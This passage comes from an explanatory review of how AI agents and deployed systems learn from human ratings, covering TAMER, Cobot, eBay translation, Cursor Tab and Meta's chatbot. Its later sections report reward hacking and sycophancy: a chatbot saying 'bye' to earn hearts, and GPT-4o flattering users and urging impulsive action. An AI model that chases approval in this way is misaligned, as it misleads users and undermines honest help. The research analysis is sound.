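The evidence for most of the other differences is weaker than the paper suggests. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, but Bignold and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1146, which they justified by the small number of participants. That number is exactly the p-value they obtained for how well the agent seemed to follow advice, so they appear to have set the threshold after seeing the results. At 0.05, only the differences in accuracy and in the number of steps with advice would be significant. The difference in accuracy is so large that the choice of threshold doesn't matter.

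### Why a late rating is worse than a late recommendation

Bignold and colleagues suggest that latency, the time a person takes to decide and press a key, explains the gap in accuracy. In Mountain Car the best action stays the same for many steps, so a recommendation that arrives one step late is usually still correct. But a late rating applies to whatever the agent has done in the meantime, and an untrained agent has often taken a different action from the one the person meant to rate.

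Suppose a trainer never misjudges anything but always responds one step late. The best direction changes once every 20 steps, and the untrained agent picks one of its three actions at random. A late recommendation is wrong only at the step where the direction changes, so it is right 95% of the time. A late rating is right only if the action it was meant for and the action it reaches are both correct or both incorrect. The probability of this is

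(1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9, or about 56%

If the trainer only ever praises, the late praise reaches a correct action just one time in three.

These figures are close to the observed gap, so latency could account for nearly all of it if nearly every rating was late. Maps of the errors also fit this explanation. The advisers' mistakes clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while the raters' mistakes were scattered across all positions and speeds. But Bignold and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that an adviser can follow a simple rule and anticipate the next state, whereas a rater has to assess each combination of state and action and can't predict what the agent will choose. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes. One way to test for latency would be to shift every rating back by one step and see whether the ratings become more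 accurate.

If latency is the main cause, ratings should become more accurate as the agent learns, because an agent that holds one direction for 20 steps will usually still be doing the right thing when a late "yes" arrives. The result also depends heavily on the task. In Tetris, each piece needs its own placement, so a late recommendation would be wrong too. The pieces also fall slowly enough for people to rate each one on time. Unlike TAMER, which spreads each rating over several earlier steps, the agent in this study made no allowance for delay. The study is therefore good evidence that hurried ratings can be nearly useless, but it can't show that people are generally worse at judging than at recommending.

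### What people tried to tell a robot in a kitchen

Trainers who have only a reward button may use it to try to communicate things that a reward can't convey. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had untrained people teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. They wanted to know whether people use rewards to judge what has just happened, as reinforcement learning assumes. They found that people also used rewards to guide what the robot would do next.

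Suppose Sophie has just turned away from the table, and the trainer wants Sophie to pick up a bowl. The trainer gives the bowl a reward to mean "use this". An ordinary learner credits the reward to the last action, so Sophie becomes more likely to turn away from the table.

Thomaz and Breazeal then gave trainers a separate way to guide the robot. A trainer could point out an object on the screen, and Sophie would try actions that involved it. They compared this version with the original in a study of 28 non-experts.

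| Average per trainer | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Guidance roughly halved the work, but pointing at an object also gives the agent information that a reward doesn't contain. That information may explain more of the improvement than any increase in the rewards' accuracy does.

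To guide the robot well, trainers also had to know when it needed help. In another version, Sophie looked at the objects it might use before it acted. CogSci Summaries, a website that condenses research papers, reports that trainers then gave more guidance when the robot was uncertain and less when it knew what to do. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, recommends this kind of display because people change how they reward an agent as they learn how it works. But according to a later paper by Li and colleagues, the gaze only reduced unnecessary guidance and didn't make the robot learn better.

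In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback for a Social Learning Agent*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal describe negative ratings as being about both what the agent has done and what the trainer intends it to do next. Someone who says "bad" when a robot picks up the wrong spoon probably also wants it to put the spoon down. A standard learner only lowers its estimate of how good it is to pick up the spoon in that situation. The robot is still holding the spoon, so the trainer may conclude that it ignored the criticism.

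The researchers therefore made the robot try to reverse an action after a negative rating. CogSci Summaries reports that the robot learned faster and that the change helped people feel it was taking notice. Reversing could plausibly speed up learning even if people's ratings stayed the same, because undoing a mistake returns the robot to a state from which it can try something better. The method can't help with actions that can't be reversed, such as cracking an egg.

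The kitchen experiments may also partly explain the surplus of praise that Knox and Stone blamed for loops. When people could reward the robot itself, separately from the objects around it, their positive and negative rewards became more balanced. Some of the earlier praise may have been encouragement, which a learner would have mistaken for approval of a particular action. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, hypothesized that a robot's cute appearance makes people's ratings even more positive.

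### Showing trainers the agent's uncertainty or its score

An interface can also show the trainer how learning is going. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) tested two such displays with TAMER agents that played Tetris. People trained the agents over the internet, as often as they liked for seven days. Sixteen trainers saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar for each game that showed how many lines the agent had cleared. The remaining 19 saw a bar for each piece that showed how uncertain the agent was about where to put it.

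The researchers calculated uncertainty from the distance between the current board and boards the trainer had already rated. The distance d is small when two boards have similar features, such as column heights and holes. The agent found the three nearest rated boards and took a weighted sum:

U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

Suppose the three distances are 2, 4 and 6. The uncertainty is 1.1 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.2. If the trainer then rates the current board, that board becomes its own nearest neighbour at a distance of 0, and the other two neighbours are at 2 and 4. The uncertainty falls to 0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, whether the trainer presses the right key or the wrong one.

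In the next table, the first three rows are multiples of the result for trainers who saw only the game.

| | Uncertainty display | Score display |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Pieces played during training | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Ratings given | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Lines per game by the final agent (926.5 with no display) | 645.1 | 1,241.8 |

Both displays made people train for longer. Judging by the number of ratings per piece played, people who saw the uncertainty bars rated about 1.4 times as often as people with no display, while people who saw the score rated only about a third as often. But the people who gave the most ratings trained the agents that cleared the fewest lines.

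Li and colleagues compare this to a saying about organisations, "you get what you measure". They suspect that trainers with the uncertainty display tried to shrink the bars and paid less attention to whether their ratings were correct. Under the formula, any key press shrinks the bars. Their simulations of such trainers show only that this could have happened.

They conclude that showing the score improves the agent and that showing uncertainty makes it worse. But neither difference in final performance was significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24), and results in Tetris vary widely. There is firmer evidence that a display can greatly increase the number of ratings without reliably benefiting the agent. An earlier experiment by Knox and others, which Li and colleagues describe, used an agent designed to play worse whenever its trainer gave fewer ratings. This also drew more ratings, but the agents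 ended up performing worse.

Li and colleagues also gave trainers a personality questionnaire. In the uncertainty group, trainers who described themselves as more empathetic tended to have agents that did worse (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). But the researchers calculated 24 such correlations, and among that many, chance alone would produce at least one p-value this low nearly 10% of the time.

### Keys, pointers, voices and faces

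*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) sorts ratings by how people convey them. Explicit feedback is deliberate, such as a key press or a spoken "good". Implicit feedback comes from social signals such as facial expressions, body language and tone of voice. Intrinsic feedback comes from biological signals that people produce automatically, especially brain activity.

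Most researchers have collected explicit feedback through a screen. In Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's table of selected work on interactive reinforcement learning, 14 of 22 entries used a graphical interface, three used voice commands and one used facial expressions. Several of these projects collected instructions or demonstrations instead of ratings.

| Input | What the person has to do | Likely source of error |
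|---|---|---|
| Two keys | Decide and press | The press arrives late and reaches another action |
| Slider or pointer | Keep moving it as the agent's behaviour changes | The pointer stays in place when attention wanders |
| Speech | Say a word | The word takes time to say, and software may mishear it |
| Facial expression | Nothing deliberate | The expression may concern something other than the agent |
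| Brain signal | Wear electrodes | The signal is small compared with other brain activity |

Zhang and colleagues argue that having to concentrate on pressing the right key distracts people, and they consider GUIDE's mouse pointer more natural. The pointer also makes the delay simpler to handle, because a fixed shift replaces spreading each key press over earlier steps. But a trainer using a pointer has no way to give no rating, so if they look away while it is at +0.6, the agent keeps receiving +0.6 for whatever it does.

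A person also needs a free hand and some attention to give deliberate ratings. In Mathewson and Pilarski's experiment, people controlled a simulated robot with muscle signals from the right forearm while they rated it with keys under the left hand. The robot had to learn to match the movement of one arm with the other. Mathewson and Pilarski were interested in artificial limbs, which users have to control and train at the same time.

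People tended to give fewer ratings when they also had to control the robot, but the difference was not significant. Several said it was hard to concentrate on both. The quality of the muscle signals did not differ significantly between the conditions either. Mathewson and Pilarski conclude that people can rate without controlling the robot any worse, but with 13 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of control.

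Trainers soon stop pressing keys, but they keep making facial expressions, which take no extra effort and so are an attractive source of ratings. Li, Dibeklioğlu and Whiteson (2020), in *Facial Feedback For Reinforcement Learning*, had 561 people train TAMER agents in a version of the video game Super Mario, and investigated whether a program could interpret the trainers' expressions as ratings. However, a trainer's expression may be a reaction to a noise in the room or to the trainer's own mistake, rather than to what the agent did.

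Other researchers have found faces and gestures difficult to use alone. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies how robots can learn to help people, says that learning only from implicit feedback was "just so hard" that she now combines it with explicit feedback. In one of her studies, people played Space Invaders with a small robot beside them and could praise or criticise it as they played. Her current interface has one button for "good job" and one for "bad job". Combining the two sources makes sense because a robot can use the button presses to learn what a particular person's expressions usually mean.

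### Reading a rating from the brain

When people notice an error, their brain activity changes in a characteristic way within half a second. Electrodes on the scalp can record this change, which is called an *error-related potential*. Poole and Lee describe it as a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event, followed by a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The response could therefore end before a person has time to move a wrist, which took Mathewson and Pilarski's participants 660 milliseconds. An agent that could read this response would get a rating after a short and fairly predictable delay.

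The signal is hard to detect because the electrodes also pick up noise from many other processes. Poole and Lee show a clear example of the two peaks from one person, but it is an average of 185 trials. Averaging n trials reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so the noise here is about one fourteenth of what it would be in a single trial. An agent that learns while it acts has to decide from only one trial per action whether the person saw an error.

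Even a fairly good decoder becomes less useful as the agent improves. Suppose a program detects 80% of the errors a person notices, but also reports an error after 20% of correct actions. If half of the agent's actions are wrong, then 80% of the reports are true. Once only one action in ten is wrong, the proportion falls to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%

Most of the reported errors are now false alarms, although the decoder hasn't changed. The same arithmetic applies to a program that reads faces and a trainer who sometimes presses the wrong key.

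The brain also responds this way to a person's own errors. If someone controls one part of a robot and judges the rest, as Mathewson and Pilarski's participants did, the signal alone may not show whose mistake it was.

We can't yet rank these inputs by accuracy, because researchers have measured them in different ways. Bignold and colleagues found that ratings by key agreed with a known best policy about half the time. Yu and colleagues' 76% for two buttons measures only consistency, and their workers judged whole clips. A fair comparison would have the same people rate the same agent with each input, in a task whose best action is known.

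### Testing the raters as well as the interface

A shared research platform makes such comparisons easier because researchers can change the interface or the people while keeping the games and the recording of ratings the same. Zhang and colleagues ran GUIDE on one such platform, *CREW*, and gave each trainer six short cognitive tests beforehand. In one, people clicked as soon as the screen turned from yellow to green. In another, they had five seconds to line up a ball with a target by eye. Others tested the ability to rotate shapes mentally or work out the pattern in a ball's movements.

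These abilities could affect ratings. People who react slowly give late ratings, and people who can't predict where an agent is going have to wait for the result before rating it. Researchers can use such tests to check whether a new display helps everyone or only people who would have rated well anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that the trainers with the best scores tended to produce better agents, but a combined score doesn't show which ability was responsible.

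### What a display can't show

A trainer and an agent may see different things. In GUIDE's treasure game, the agent sees only the parts of the maze it has explored. A trainer with the same view can judge whether the agent is searching sensibly, but not whether it has turned toward the treasure. A trainer who could see the whole maze could judge both, and might praise a left turn at one junction and criticise it at another that looks identical to the agent. A model that learns to predict the ratings would give that turn a value of about 0, the average of +1 and −1, so the agent would learn nothing from the two ratings even though both were correct.

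Speed is harder to deal with outside a simulation. Experimenters can slow a game down or pause it after every move, but a walking robot can't pause halfway through a step. Mathewson and Pilarski's robot chose a new action about every 30 milliseconds, so it took around 20 actions in the time a person needed to react to one. People mostly waited until the robot's arm was still before they rated it, so the agent got the least feedback on the movements that were hardest to get right.

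A display also shows only what has happened so far, often from a single angle. A robot hand in front of a cup can look as if it is holding the cup. A trainer may press "yes" for every box a robot stacks neatly, even if the heaviest ones are on top and the stack collapses overnight. To prevent the collapse, the trainer would have had to foresee it, because a "no" pressed the next morning would fall far outside even Deep TAMER's four-second window.

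## How do deployed systems learn from their users' ratings?

Deployed systems usually learn from users by treating each rating as a reward for a single output. Many also train a model to predict ratings for unrated outputs. The raters in the experiments so far had agreed to judge an agent or its work, but a user who has come to buy a phone charger or finish some code has little reason to rate anything.

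Few users rate answers, and those who do aren't a random sample. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 7,000 are good. One user in 100 presses thumbs-up after a good answer, but only one in 500 presses thumbs-down after a bad one. The company receives 70 positive ratings and 6 negative ones, so the approval rate is 92%, although only 70% of the answers were good. Collecting more ratings in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

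Users also judge only the output they see, and nobody pays them to be careful or tells them what four stars should mean.

### One output, one rating

Researchers call this the *bandit* setting. The name comes from "one-armed bandit" slot machines, as Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* A gambler who pulls one machine's lever learns what that machine pays, but not what another would have paid. Similarly, a rating for one translation doesn't show how the user would have rated another.

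In a *contextual* bandit, the learner sees an input x, such as a sentence to translate, before it chooses an output y. It tries to maximise only the rating r for that output. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, which rules out loops but also prevents the learner from discovering that a clarifying question now leads to a better answer two turns later.

The basic update is

θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇log π(y|x)

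where b is a *baseline*, often the average of earlier ratings. This is COACH's rule, except that the program, not the rater, compares the output with what is usual.

Suppose a system has one weight for each of two translations, A and B, and chooses each with probability 0.5. The step size is 0.1, users' average rating so far is 4.5 stars, and a user now gives A four stars.

| | r − b | Probability of A after the update |
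|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 4 | 0.60 |
| Baseline of 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.49 |

Without a baseline, any number of stars makes the output more probable. This evens out over many ratings, because B also gains whenever users see it. When ratings are scarce, though, the translation users happen to see first gains an early advantage. Kreutzer and colleagues found a running-average baseline particularly useful when the rewards were noisy.

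The update also assumes that the current policy produced the output. If an older version produced it, the learner can reweight the update to account for the change in the output's probability, as Deep COACH does. But commercial translation systems normally show every user only the highest-scoring translation, so their records contain no ratings of the alternatives.

### A chat-room agent with 254 raters

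In 2000, an agent called Cobot learned from people in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. As Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot*, the agent spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held between five and twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, including staying silent, bringing up sport or politics, introducing two people, commenting on the mood of the room and starting a "roll call", a word game in which others repeat a phrase they agree with.

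Anyone could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. Cobot also counted some of LambdaMOO's ordinary gestures, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker ratings. It learned a separate policy for each person and chose its actions from a mixture of the policies of everyone present. Isbell and colleagues expected a few people to do most of the rating, and this design kept those few from deciding how Cobot treated everyone else.

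In five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, so at most about 5% of its actions got any feedback. Of the 254 people who rated it, 218 did so 20 times or fewer. One person, "User M", supplied 594 ratings, nearly a fifth of the total.

Cobot learned what its most active raters wanted, even though its average reward fell over the five months, which would normally be a sign that learning had failed. Its policy for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time, matching that user's ratings, and its behaviour shifted strongly toward roll calls whenever User M was in the room. For most other people, the policy stayed close to random because they had rated too little or shown no clear preference.

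Isbell and colleagues say the reward fell because people grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed and because satisfied users stopped rating. User M and another dedicated rater gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their preferences. Two people are weak evidence, and without a comparison group nobody can say how much boredom contributed. Still, a company that tracks only its total of positive ratings could mistake a satisfied user for one it has lost.

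### Shoppers' stars

Star ratings can be plentiful and still be useless for training. Kreutzer and colleagues worked with eBay, which translated product titles from English into Spanish. A shopper who moved the mouse over a title saw the original and five stars for rating the translation. The researchers collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars. (This was the project whose failure led Kreutzer to study student raters under laboratory conditions.)

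Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations that shoppers had rated. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). For one packet of bean seeds, shoppers gave the translated title 1 star and the experts gave it 4.66. The experts also agreed little with one another (0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the task was hard even for them. But Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that shoppers were often rating something other than the translation, such as the product, its picture or the purchase as a whole.

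The researchers then tried to improve a translation system with the ratings. BLEU, as before, measures overlap with a human translation.

| What the system learned from | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No further training | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| The same ratings, shuffled at random | 28.19 |
| All the logged translations, treated as correct | 34.47 |
| Only translations with five stars | 34.35 |
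| A random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

Real ratings worked no better than shuffled ones. The large gains in the lower half of the table came from practice with product titles, which the system hadn't seen before. Choosing the titles by their star ratings made no significant difference. A company that had tested only the five-star version might have credited its users' ratings with a gain of six points.

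Another version used a model that predicted shoppers' ratings. The predicted ratings of its translations rose, but its BLEU score hardly changed, because the model greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

Shoppers' behaviour was more useful than their ratings. When someone searched eBay in Spanish, eBay translated the query, found products and translated their titles into Spanish. The researchers kept 164,065 titles that people had clicked and rewarded the system for using the shopper's words. For a search for "candado" (lock), the reward favoured that word over "cerradura", another word for a lock. The score for matching queries rose from 46 to 68, compared with about 63 after training on the logged translations alone. BLEU reached 34.52, only slightly above the 34.39 from training on the clicked titles without the extra reward. The improvement was therefore mostly in matching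 queries, which is what the reward measured.

### Eleven rounds of deployment

Real-time ratings worked much better when the users had a stake in the result. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022), a person and an agent played a game in which they collected sets of matching cards in a 3D world. The person led and typed instructions for the agent to carry out, and could press a positive or negative button at any moment while the agent moved.

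To turn button presses into rewards, the researchers shifted each press back by 0.2 seconds to allow for reaction time. They then added up the presses between one action and the next and kept only the sign, so two positive presses and one negative press gave +1. If an action had no reward, they gave it the reward of the next rewarded action, up to eight steps later. This raised the share of actions with a reward from 63% to 82%. In a sample they checked by hand, about 7% of rewards were wrong.

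The agent learned as a contextual bandit. It used the update above without a baseline, since the rewards were already +1 or −1. It also capped the correction for older policies at 1. If the agent had taken a punished action with probability 0.4 and would now take it with probability 0.04, the punishment counted a tenth as much. Suhr and Artzi used this correction to keep training on negative examples stable.

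The researchers started with a policy trained on 8,790 instructions from games between two people. In each of eleven rounds, people played with the current agent, and the researchers then retrained it from scratch on all the data collected so far. The project covered 46,573 instructions and cost about $16,000, or 34 cents per instruction. The share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, with most of the gain in the first six rounds.

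Part of that gain could have come from people learning to give easier instructions. To check, Suhr and Artzi ran the first and last agents at the same time and assigned them to players at random, without telling the players which they had. The first agent now scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%. People's adaptation therefore explained roughly a fifth of the improvement, and the agent's learning explained the rest. Few studies of deployed systems include this test, and without it a company can't tell whether an improvement came from changes in its model or in its customers' behavior.

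A second experiment compared five versions over five rounds. An agent that learned only from positive presses improved more slowly, reaching 76.8% in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for one that learned from both positive and negative presses. Another began with a quarter of the human games and rose from 34.8% to 64.2%, but in its first round people gave positive ratings to only 2% of their games with it. Most companies couldn't release a product that poor to collect ratings. Feedback was also about as useful as an equivalent number of new games between two people, which cost more to collect.

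These users were more like trainers than shoppers, since they were paid crowdworkers who had passed a quiz, knew their feedback would train the agent, and scored more points when it did well. As the agent improved, the share of its actions that received a positive press rose from 44.9% to 60.3%, whereas Cobot's satisfied users stopped giving feedback.

### Hearts as a reward

Meta's chatbot has many users but gets little feedback from each one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained versions of it to get "love" reactions, the heart a user can add by pressing and holding on a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one.

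The team wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To test the last of these, they checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, the same rise in thumbs-up with 5% higher odds, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. This doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay, since someone who enjoys chatting may both react more and return more often.

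The team then trained a classifier, which they call P[Love], to predict from the conversation and the reply whether a user would add a heart. They used a million training replies and chose them so that 10% had hearts, which gave the classifier enough positive examples. They labeled every other reply 0, even though most people who leave no heart are not expressing disapproval. TAMER's designers refused to interpret missing feedback this way. Doing so causes less harm here because the classifier has to rank replies, not identify the ones users disliked.

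The classifier scores a reply that received a heart higher than one that didn't 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with each version's change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues recommend using it to check a new version before release, alongside tests of helpfulness and safety.

Using the classifier as a reward is riskier. The team combined it with two other reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The team kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight for hearts, and tried each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

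| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts compared with the baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

An increase of 28% means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

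The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, although Han and colleagues write that the gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. People often add a heart as they leave, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said "bye" in every turn, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but in one of their examples it answers a greeting by saying how nice the chat has been and wishing the user a wonderful day. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, but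 they haven't tested this.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly improving chat models in production, reports similar trouble with models that predict a thumbs-up or whether the user will continue. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question before it, so a model trained on thumbs favors long answers over clarifying questions. Users also give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, and the paper connects this with the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

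A model can also predict ratings from the conversation around a reply instead of the reply's quality, which is a problem. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict ratings by recognising the use. It can also rely on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

*CharacterFlywheel* uses these predictions as one of several scores for ranking alternative replies, and selects training examples from those replies. It doesn't use the predictions as direct rewards in online learning. Ranking probably reduces the last two problems, because all the replies in a ranking answer the same conversation, but it doesn't remove a preference for long answers or warm farewells.

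### Accepting a suggestion

Some companies learn from what users do instead of asking them for ratings. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Acceptance doesn't always show whether a suggestion was good. A programmer may accept one to use half of it and delete the rest, or ignore a correct one because they have already typed the line. But programmers either accept or don't accept every suggestion they see, so Cursor doesn't depend on the few who would click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

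Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company's own account, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 60% the expected reward is +0.35, and at 10% it is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. For a different threshold t, a designer could use rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion and jumps to other places in the code.

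The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and filter its output. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had used a small separate model that calculated a single score from 11 features of each situation, and it showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to suggest nothing, because the model already had a much richer representation of the code.

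The basic bandit update needs outputs from the current policy, so Cursor releases new versions of Tab throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which is practical because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Suhr and Artzi, by comparison, collected an average of about 4,200 instructions per round.

Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01.

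| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

On this reading, programmers got about as much help with fewer interruptions, which is what the reward encourages. The figures are the company's own, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't say how long the comparison ran, how many people it included or whether the accepted code was better. Cursor has since extended the approach to its coding agent, Composer.

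The bandit problem remains when the model stays silent, because nobody finds out whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. The model can learn that it has become too cautious only if it still makes some suggestions in situations where it would usually stay silent.

### When the user can't check the result

Most of these projects lasted weeks or months and had engineers watching the results. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a small model that learns from its user every night without supervision, as a model on a phone might. All the users were simulated, which allowed 127 separate runs of up to a year.

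In most of the experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in a simulated online store. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and after each one the simulated user reacted in words. At night it trained on the attempts judged successful. Depending on the experiment, that judgment came from the true outcome, the shopping model itself or a "feedback sense", a second small model that read the user's reaction but was not shown the shopping model's actions.

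Kongsilp built three versions of the feedback sense, which converted each reaction into one of four scores or "unclear". Only clear approval produced a lesson. Any such conversion discards information. For example, "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" could both become 0.8, as Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. In Kongsilp's system, politeness caused more serious errors than this loss of information.

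The table gives average scores out of 100 on fixed test tasks after 14 days. Plain users reacted directly to the outcome, while realistic users could also be vague or thank the model for trying. The rows come from four experiments. In each, learning from the true outcome led to a score of 62 or 63.

| Who or what chose the lessons | Simulated users | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no learning) | Plain | 14.2 |
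| The true outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| The shopping model itself | Plain | 27.0 |
| Feedback sense, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 |
| Feedback sense, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Feedback sense, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 |

The average for version 2 combines two runs that reached 55 and 57 with three that fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each of those three, the feedback sense had wrongly classified one to three polite farewells as successes. In one case, the model bought nothing for a simulated shopper, who thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the failed attempt became a lesson. A run might have only a few lessons on its first night, so one mistake could be most of what the model learned.

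Version 3 first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it counted 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as successes, while version 2 counted 15.8%. But Kongsilp designed version 3 after seeing version 2 fail, and its instructions included an example almost identical to one of those farewells. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth run collapsed after one bad lesson.

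The four good runs then declined, scoring between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the runs that learned from the true outcome. The small number of lessons is one possible cause, but some runs with even fewer had held their gains for two weeks, and Kongsilp leaves the question open. The task also limits the findings, because the models learned little more than to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out.

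The last experiment used simulated customer service conversations, in which the customer couldn't see the database that showed whether the agent had done the job. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and said everything was perfect, even though the agent had failed to cancel them. The feedback sense interpreted such thanks correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failed tasks. After 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had fallen from 23% to 4%.

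Runs that learned only from true successes also fell, to 13%, so bad lessons weren't the only cause. With three runs of each kind, the difference between these runs and those that learned from customers' thanks wasn't significant. It was clearer on airline tasks, where the runs that learned from true successes finished at 35% and those that learned from thanks finished at 2%.

Kongsilp advises trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, learning nothing from unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes wherever they exist. The experiments can't measure how often real customers thank an agent for work it hasn't done. But the first rule fits what Han and colleagues saw among real users, who gave hearts to factual answers that seemed correct. Han and colleagues' classifier was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

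## What does a model learn when it is trained on its users' approval?

A model trained on its users' approval learns to do whatever earns approval most easily, which can include agreeing with people who are wrong. Researchers call such agreement *sycophancy*. It is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

### Two answers and one weight

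A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased the user. Helpful answers usually please people, since someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula is happy to get one that works. But users may rate a true answer poorly because it is unwelcome, or rate a wrong one highly because they can't tell it is wrong. Training makes the higher-scoring answer more probable whether or not it helps the user. A correct answer may also require knowledge the model lacks, while the model needs only the user's message to agree with them.

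Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a restaurant, and the plan has a serious flaw. The company scores each answer for quality and for predicted approval, both from 0 to 1, and gives approval a weight w:

R = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

| Answer | Quality | Approval | R at w = 0.2 | R at w = 0.4 | R at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw bluntly | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
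| Praises the plan | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The two answers score the same at w = 0.5. Training favours the blunt answer at lower weights and the praise at higher ones. If a tactful answer that points out the flaw had a quality of 0.9 and an approval of 0.6, praise would beat it only at weights above 0.71. But the model has to write such an answer before training can reinforce it.

A company can also cross the threshold without giving any one signal a large weight. Suppose it adds three new signals with a weight of 0.2 each, and all three happen to give these answers the same scores as the thumbs ratings. If it added any one of them alone, the blunt answer would still score well above the praise, 0.78 to 0.48. With all three, the praise scores higher, 0.64 to 0.54, even though each signal looked harmless when the company tested it separately.

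### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar may have happened to ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

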